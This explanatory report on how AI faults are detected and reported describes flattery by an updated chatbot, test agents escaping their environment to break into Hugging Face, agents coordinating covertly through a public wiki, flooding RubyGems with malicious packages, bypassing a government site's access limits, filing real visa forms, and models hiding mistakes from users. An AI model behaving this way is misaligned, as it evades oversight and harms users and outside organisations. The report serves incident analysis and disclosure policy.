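On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations praising hunger, which it supplied.

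OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. It had done well in most of the company's tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, which no launch test measured. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users.

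One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A trial that measures approval is a poor way to detect flattery in a model trained to win approval. The testers' unease was better evidence because it did not depend on user ratings.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Detection took about three days, and OpenAI published a first explanation later that week.

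The fault was easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations and reached everyone almost at once. It's harder to say who noticed first, since users were complaining while OpenAI was watching its own data. Users also had less information because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it.

### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

A fault that affects only a few requests can last much longer. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's servers began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for very long documents, and those requests got worse answers. Users started complaining early that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones.

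Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of answers disappoint users even when everything is working. If every misrouted request also produces a disappointing answer, the total rises only to about 5.8%, which could easily look like an ordinary bad week. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared traffic among its servers made the fault much more common. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On the same assumptions, about 20% of answers would then disappoint users.

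Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the first bug appeared. By then there were two more. One began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that caused it. The other began at about the same time and sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word. Anthropic reversed the change that caused this bug for one model on 4 September, then for another on 12 September after noticing more user reports.

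The bugs overlapped, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages tended to go there too, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others had no trouble. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. User reports therefore gave engineers examples to examine as well as an early warning. Even with these examples, the word-dropping bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

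A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding that bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper bug.

Anthropic told users about the investigation on its public status page (*Model output quality*, 2025), and by 12 September it had reported there that it had identified the causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September.

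### Waymo taxis and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and school buses in Austin carry cameras that film vehicles that fail to stop.

The fault probably dates from 20 August 2025, when Waymo released the earliest software it later recalled, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began its investigation after seeing media coverage of the incident. The investigation opened on 17 October, 58 days after the software release.

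FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* describes how the Atlanta case also led Austin's school district to check its own footage. The cameras had recorded Waymo cars passing the district's buses since the first week of classes in August, but nobody had looked for a pattern.

On 5 November, Waymo told the district in a letter that software updates were in place. The district later told NHTSA about 19 incidents, five of them after that letter. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates the main update to 17 November and reports that Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations. But on 1 December, a Waymo car received the district's 20th citation of the school year. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused, according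 to Community Impact (2025).

Waymo notified NHTSA on 10 December of a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of a software update. It covered software versions released before 5 November, so the later passes involved either cars still running old software or a problem the update had not fixed.

Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, put the total at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gave 23. Using the higher figure, 14 passes occurred in the 11 weeks before Waymo's letter and ten in the ten weeks after it, which is a small drop at best, since schools were closed for part of the second period. Nobody has published how often Waymo cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly, so these counts can't confirm or refute the comparison with human drivers.

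One of the later passes had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes how the car stopped for the bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed that the remote assistant could be wrong.

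The January pass is one of the few failures of a released product in 2026 with such a detailed public record. Most detailed accounts published that year concern AI agents that companies were still training or testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents in the remaining cases were in training or evaluation, often without the safeguards used in released products, so these cases provide little evidence of how often commercial products fail. They are useful for studying detection because the developer has records of what its agents did and the outside organisation has records of what happened on its own computers.

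In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the intrusion's first action to 9 July and its last to 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off access.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits monitoring software that uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose they were. It first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

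OpenAI did not yet know that it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to its technical report on the incident. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, which helped both companies realise that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

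OpenAI recognised what its agents had done 11 days after their first action at Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face the same day. But it had seen signs of trouble as early as late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an internal software store as a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board again, but they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They made repairs, and testing resumed two days later.

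OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July crash had not understood the importance of the message board. About 55 days passed between the team's observation in late May and the discovery on 20 July. The team was like a nurse who sees one wrong dose and mentions it to a colleague. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which may also have made matters worse.

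OpenAI is the main source for these missed warnings. The outside researchers who visited its offices focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit.

### Agents that outsiders traced from public data

DseWiki is a German website for programmers that almost nobody had edited in years. On 24 May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks began using it to pass each other answers. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting the posts, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, including backup copies of pages they expected to lose.

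The moderator found the problem in nine days but could only clean up after it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors using OpenAI's own network began browsing the site on 21 June and that the edits stopped the next day. OpenAI staff had probably found the agents and shut them down, which would mean OpenAI took about 28 days to recognise the fault. One more burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July.

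OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on 5 September, 76 days after the visits and one day after a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective published its findings. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) includes no date from OpenAI for when it learned about the wiki, but unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a research matter because it did not consider it a security breach. It did send a report to the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived.

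The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records. After the Hugging Face break-in, they wondered whether other agents had left traces on the public internet. They asked an AI model what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, searched some of those sites, and rebuilt the deleted pages from DseWiki's edit history. They also published their data. Another researcher followed it up within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and Fortune (2026) soon reported several more affected sites.

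One of these leads concerned RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) trace the earliest upload by an agent to 5 May. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages, many of them malicious, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days.

RubyGems noticed the flood of packages within a week of the first upload but had no explanation for it. Security companies were puzzled because the packages collected public information from UK local government websites. Another 122 days passed before the researchers publicly linked the packages to OpenAI on 11 September.

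Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, which is weak evidence because anyone could have chosen those names. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the RubyGems agents had used the same retrieval methods as the wiki agents and had accessed 49 of the same files, which is better evidence. OpenAI confirmed the incident on the day the findings appeared. In a statement to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey of Reuters, it described the agents' tasks as benign.

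The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. OpenAI has not said when it found out. The public packages don't show whether the agents' attempt to steal users' access keys succeeded, or why the agents chose this approach. Finding out why would require OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning.

### Cases that the developer found first

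On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. When an Australian government website with Medicare statistics refused it access to some data, it got around the restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The site held no individual medical records.

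OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' behaviour. The Australian government had not noticed it. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 30 days after finding the breach, by writing to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security weaknesses. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". That could account for some of the delay, but a short warning would have let the government start its own investigation sooner.

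The government was also fairly slow. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, took five days to alert the country's cyber security authorities. The prime minister said investigators would also look at why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An audit reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that, for 71% of its data breaches, the agency had taken at least 50 days after learning of the breach to notify the privacy regulator. Those breaches came under different rules, but slow notification is not confined to AI companies.

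Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security executive, points out that organisations often keep logs for only 90 days. Under such a policy, the records from 18 June would have been deleted on 16 September, the day after the cyber security authorities heard about the breach.

Anthropic found a smaller case itself. On 18 July, one of its models under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company detected the tip 72 days later, around 28 September, and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, whereas in the Medicare case the developer also spent a month deciding what to report and how.

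Another of Anthropic's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported this to the government and that officials processed none of the applications.

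In September, OpenAI published six further cases under a new disclosure policy. In some, models hid mistakes from users or left instructions for later versions of themselves. The earliest case dated from October 2025, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Developers can find such faults in their own records, but a user would struggle to notice an instruction addressed to a future model.

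It is harder to date when Google noticed its case. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life and others reported that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. Google took about four months to confirm this publicly. That period covers both detection and notification, so Google may have noticed late, investigated slowly or waited to announce it.

### Faults that never become a case report

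Case reports cover only faults that someone has noticed, so recorded detection delays skew short, especially for recent faults. In early December 2026, the recorded delay for a fault that began that June can be at most about six months. If another fault from June takes two years to find, it will not enter the record until 2028.

The date of discovery also depends on when someone starts looking. Austin searched its footage after hearing about Atlanta. OpenAI found the Medicare breach three weeks after it announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and volunteers traced the RubyGems packages a week after the wiki story appeared. The surge in discoveries in the second half of 2026 may therefore reflect more searching, and it does not prove that agents had started to misbehave more often.

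Public attention then favours certain cases. A breach of a government website brings a statement from the prime minister, whereas a wrong dose that one nurse catches may not be reported outside the ward. Outsiders' discoveries may also be overrepresented, as in published audits, because a developer can fix many of its own faults without announcing them. When OpenAI's monitors caught an escaped model within 15 minutes in September, there was much less for outsiders to investigate. Counting the cases below is therefore a poor way to judge whether developers or outsiders find more faults.

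These accounts can be selective. Hoefer observes that a candid report could help someone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. Outside investigators also have reasons to be cautious. METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this influenced some editorial decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Some records give the wrong dates. The OECD's public incident monitor has two machine-written entries on the DseWiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. A delay calculated from these dates would be wrong by two or three years.

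### The cases compared

Each delay is measured from the fault's earliest known effect. If the first people to notice a fault could not stop it, this section also lists the developer's delay.

| Case | What failed | Who noticed first | Evidence | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products in public use** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Update flattered users | Expert testers had doubts before launch; users and OpenAI saw the fault afterwards | Hands-on testing, user feedback | About 3 days | 1 to 4 days |
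| Claude, 2025 | Three server bugs made answers worse | Users | Their own conversations | About 3 weeks for the first bug | At most about 3 weeks |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Taxis passed stopped school buses | News media, then the Austin school district | Reports from Atlanta, bus cameras | 33 to 58 days | Regulator learned from the media; recall notice came 54 days after its inquiry opened |
| **Agents in training or evaluation** | | | | | |
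| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents escaped a test and broke into a company | Hugging Face; OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs | Security monitoring | Under 5 days for Hugging Face, 11 for OpenAI | Same day |
| DseWiki, 2026 | Agents used a website to share answers | A moderator | Edits to the site | 9 days for the moderator, probably 28 for OpenAI | Probably 76 days to a public statement |
| RubyGems, 2026 | Agents flooded a software library | RubyGems | Uploaded packages | At most 7 days for RubyGems, unknown for OpenAI | Unknown; outsiders made the link public 122 days after sign-ups closed |
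| Medicare website, 2026 | Agent got round access restrictions | OpenAI | Review of its models' activity | 54 days | 30 days |
| Philadelphia police, 2026 | Model sent a false tip | Anthropic | Not known | 72 days | Up to about 11 days |
| US visa forms, 2026 | Model used a real website instead of a practice copy | Apparently Anthropic | Not known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini, 2026 | Model entered three companies' systems | Unknown | Not known | Unknown | Unknown; about 4 months from breach to public confirmation |

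## What incident databases and reporting channels capture

Many people who find a way round a chatbot's safety rules post it on social media. Someone who wants the fault repaired, or at least recorded, has to find the right organisation and fill in its form. Most entries in incident databases come from news reports instead.

### Twelve places to send a report

Before building their reporting system, FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ones. Four belonged to developers. Anthropic and Google had one each, and OpenAI had two. The rest belonged to security organisations, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and to groups that collect records of AI failures. The OECD's was a framework that some governments use among themselves, so the public couldn't fill it in.

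Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, most of them in North America and Europe. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted detailed ones. The study describes five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.
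- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and sorts them into different categories, so a report written for one doesn't translate easily to another.
- Forms range from seven fields to 53, yet most ask only for the model's name. To repair a flaw, a developer also needs the version and whether the reporter used the website, the programming interface or another company's product.
- Reports tend to stay where they arrive. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing them, but there is little evidence that developers tell competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
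- Some evidence is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated. Only one system, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on this.

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, although nine offer some way to make a report public. The number of fields is a poor guide to how many kinds of information a form collects. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields and covers 11 kinds, while its form for reporting content has at least 12 fields and covers eight.

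### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a university researcher finds a wording that makes Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all give dangerous instructions. These are some of the forms she might use, as they stood when Longpre and colleagues compared them:

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
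| Google | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

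She has to fill in at least 17 required fields across three forms to tell all three developers. She also has to guess which of OpenAI's forms applies, and Google may send her to another channel if it considers the issue a content problem. If the same wording works on a fourth company's model that she never tried, that company won't hear about it unless someone passes on the report. CERT can coordinate between companies, but its form adds another 13 required fields.

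FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the user answers yes to the last question, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities. The researcher answers yes only to the second question, so the form treats her report as a vulnerability and shows questions about possible attackers.

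She then selects the three models and describes the wording and how to reproduce the result. The form lists suggested recipients, including the models' developers, and she chooses among them. She can also add other developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI sends the report in a machine-readable format, by email or directly to the recipient's software, or she can download it and send it herself.

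This removes most of the duplicated typing, but each developer still has to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it matters and perhaps write back with questions. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. So far, the evidence that it works comes from security researchers who tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to measure whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs.

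The nurse with the wrong dose would have had more trouble than the researcher. An inflated dose is not a security vulnerability, so Anthropic's and Google's forms were not meant for it. FLARE-AI would accept it as a hazard, since nobody was harmed and no attacker was involved. But the nurse may not know whose model is behind the hospital's chatbot, and if she chooses "unknown", the form can't identify which developer to notify. The hospital knows which model it bought, so it is better placed to send the report.

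### Protection for people who test without permission

A researcher may also hesitate to report a flaw because finding it broke the company's rules. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, legal protection for testers, and a shared way to distribute reports. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains how these would work. Terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of these terms could prohibit ordinary safety testing too. Under a *safe harbour*, a company publishes rules for testers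 and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke them.

The standard report would state how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output, so a developer who tries them twice and gets safe answers has less reason to dismiss the report.

Longpre and Appel also want a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model hosts and app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would set a delay before public disclosure. FLARE-AI already does some of this routing, but it doesn't store reports centrally, and it lets whoever files a report decide when to publish.

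Companies have since taken up parts of the plan. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Companies that adopt the safe harbour promise not to sue researchers, give them limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support them if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. The exemptions may matter as much as the promise not to sue, since the threat described in 2024 was a ban.

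Companies can opt in to the safe harbour through their programme settings, according to HackerOne's documentation, and can then display a banner, as CyberScoop reports. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no company that had adopted the safe harbour. The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher testing one jailbreak on three companies' models would need protection from all three.

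In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public bug bounty programme for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Its older security programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The new programme excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* explains. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A wrong drug dose might qualify, though a model's general tendency to get doses wrong sometimes has no obvious specific fix.

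### Floods, duplicates and leaks

Making reports easier to send creates work for the people who receive them. If a report takes ten minutes to write and goes to ten companies that each take half an hour to check it, they spend five hours in total. Most of that time is wasted if the report is wrong.

Ordinary software companies already have this problem. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that newly disclosed software flaws rose by 18.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 36% in the second, or about 61% over the six months. The firm attributes the rise to AI agents that search for flaws. Flaws newly confirmed as used by attackers rose by only 10% in the second quarter. One of HackerOne's bounty programmes paused submissions, citing AI-assisted research, and NIST no longer adds details to every entry in the public list of flaws. An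 AI agent could also easily fill in the six fields that FLARE-AI requires.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that reporting requirements that are too broad or vague can fill a system with poor or inconsistent data. They would start by requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest voluntary. FLARE-AI instead accepts reports of every kind of flaw and relies on its opening questions to sort them. The two approaches are partly compatible, since Gailmard and colleagues worry mostly about mandatory reports. But there can also be too many voluntary reports to handle, and sorting questions help only if people answer them accurately.

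Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that duplicate reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could also swamp the system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, because a search for identical text would miss most duplicates. Such software would catch two versions of the same jailbreak, but it might also merge two different faults that give similar wrong answers. Duplicates can also help the developer see how widespread a fault is, as when twenty hospitals report the same inflated dose.

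The most serious objection is that a report may help attackers. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that when a flaw affects several companies' systems, disclosing it before they have all repaired it adds risk. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report before the repair, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with three recipients and about 26% with 30. But keeping the report from a company leaves its users exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. For a dangerous jailbreak, it makes sense to send the report to the affected developers first and to the databases later. A report of a wrong dose gives attackers very little to exploit, so there is much less reason to delay it.

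### How cases reach the databases

The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, gathers cases mainly from news coverage. Anyone can submit a case, and the database records which organisations developed and deployed the system. It held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, up from 1,140 in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

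The incidents in the AI Incident Database have little in common beyond involving AI. Its examples are a camera system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and fraudsters who used face-swapping software to pass a bank's identity check. The stated reason for keeping them together is that product teams would otherwise have no shared record of what has already gone wrong. That is a good reason to collect them, but the total number of incidents isn't a very useful measure because they differ so much in kind and severity.

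The OECD's monitor lists about 19,273 incidents and hazards, roughly 12 times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. The difference doesn't show how many incidents the database missed, because the monitor also counts hazards, builds its list largely automatically from news articles, and lists some events twice, including the DseWiki episode.

Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, runs the *Agent Incident Registry*, which records researchers' demonstrations but does not count them as real harm. The research organisation MITRE invites companies to report attacks on their AI systems confidentially, which may bring in cases that never reach the press. The US has no central database of AI incidents, though several research groups support creating one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

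News reports rarely include what an engineer needs to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public data omit an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which may be sensitive. The researchers who traced the RubyGems packages faced the same limit.

### AI incidents in company filings

Companies whose shares trade in the US must file regular reports for investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether incidents from the AI Incident Database later appeared in these filings. They began with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026.

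Chincholikar and Chawla could match only 307 of these to a US-listed company. Of the rest, 400 involved organisations they could not identify with enough confidence, 398 named no particular company, 243 involved private companies, and 41 involved foreign or delisted companies. For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

| What the filings contained | Incidents |
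|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies specifically disclosed seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. In 194 of the 278 cases where they used general language, it matched either the technology or the harm but not both. A company might warn about chatbots, for example, without mentioning the kind of harm its own chatbot had caused.

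The disclosed incidents tended to involve large losses or legal trouble. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item for Cruise, its driverless car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, were specifically disclosed.

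The exact count is a little uncertain. A second person, who independently classified a sample of incidents, disagreed about all three legal cases, and Chincholikar and Chawla put the true number of disclosures at between five and seven. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents classed as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be about 7%, or around 20 disclosures among the other 300 incidents. Even then, more than 90% of incidents would have gone undisclosed.

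Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The high rate of nondisclosure doesn't depend on them alone. When Chincholikar and Chawla removed the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the rest were still undisclosed.

Somebody looking for AI faults would learn very little from these filings, but that doesn't mean the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's embarrassing mistake may not affect a company as large as Alphabet. No general US rule required them to report AI incidents during the period. The study also left out press releases, websites and calls with investors, where a company may have discussed an incident.

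### A security company's count of agent incidents

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of cases in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026, it listed 59 publicly reported incidents dating from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

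One technology executive told IT Brew that 70 days was so long it "might as well be two years". But the figure combines detection and notification delays, which need different remedies. In the Medicare case, for example, better monitoring would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach but might not have affected the 30 days it then took to report it.

Like the delays in other case reports, the median leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet, so 70 days is probably too low.

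Manifold found that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. If so, another company using the same model usually could not tell whether it had the same problem. Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look risky and companies look secretive. But anyone can check whether a published disclosure names the model, so the 12% figure depends less on Manifold's judgement than its choice of incidents does.

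### Adverse event reports in medicine

Medicine has long collected reports of *adverse events*, harms that may be linked to a drug or device. Gailmard and colleagues describe such systems as passive because they rely on manufacturers, hospitals or patients to send in reports. The authority running such a system must decide which events count, who must report them and how soon, what information to collect, who may see it, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues see this kind of reporting as a way for governments to learn about risks that developers know more about than regulators do.

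Passive reporting works best when a failure is obvious, such as when a pump stops or a screen goes blank. An AI tool may fail by not raising an alert. Epic's original sepsis model missed two thirds of the cases in the Michigan study. The patients were already ill, so a doctor who saw one of them get worse would have had little reason to blame the software. A database of adverse events might have held no report of any of these misses. The researchers found them by reviewing all the hospital stays, including those in which the model raised no alert.

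The reports that do arrive may also be wrong about the cause. If a patient receives ten times the right dose, the hospital may record a nurse's error and never mention that the figure came from a chatbot. Conversely, someone may blame an AI tool for harm that the illness would have caused anyway. An adverse event report is a reason to investigate, and investigators may need the deployer's logs as well as the developer's.

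### Why a count is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. Databases have part of the top figure and usually none of the bottom one. The number of cases in a database depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share reported × share accepted

Suppose one chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 20 recorded incidents in a year, while another has 100,000 conversations a day and five incidents. The first has four times as many incidents in total, but the second has 25 times as many per conversation. Comparing these rates assumes that people notice and report the same share of failures in both. In the securities study, Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounts for 86 incidents and McDonald's for four. That gap reflects how many people use Google's products, and how closely journalists watch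 them, more than whose AI is more reliable.

Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. The number of cases in the AI Incident Database rose by 40% between the 2025 count and July 2026. AI systems may have failed more often, but more people were also using them, and volunteers may have added old cases. The OECD's monitor shows that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news, so the same data can support either an alarming or a reassuring conclusion. If FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, the databases will grow even if AI systems become safer.

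The databases also cannot show what share of faults each party finds. Suppose a developer finds 80 faults, repairs most of them quietly and publishes 5%, while outsiders find 20 and publish 60%. The public record then contains four faults from the developer and 12 from outsiders, so outsiders seem to have found 75% of the faults when they found 20%.

A reporting form can include a question about how the reporter discovered the fault, which would at least show who found the recorded faults. To estimate what share of all known faults each group found, someone would also need the developer's private list, including faults it repaired before anyone complained. To calculate a failure rate, they would need to know how often people used the system and have a random sample of its answers to check. The developer or the deployer usually holds that information.

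## Rules and designs for sharing monitoring and incident data

Governments can require developers and deployers to report some of the information that incident databases lack, and companies can also share it voluntarily.

An imaginary near miss makes it easier to compare the arrangements for sharing data. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that reads patients' drug charts and drafts changes for a pharmacist to approve. One night it drafts a dose ten times too high, and no pharmacist responds. The agent finds a pharmacist's password in a shared file and tries to approve the change itself. The login fails because it also needs a code from the pharmacist's phone. In the morning the pharmacist sees the failed login and deletes the draft. Nobody is harmed, but the same attempt could succeed at another hospital that uses the agent and doesn't require a code.

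### EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has detailed rules for *high-risk* systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or controls the safety of a regulated product. Article 72 requires the provider (the Act's word for the developer) to keep monitoring such a system after selling it. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, Spain's AI regulator expects the provider to track indicators of how the system is working, set automatic alerts for sudden changes, test its accuracy regularly and train the people who supervise it.

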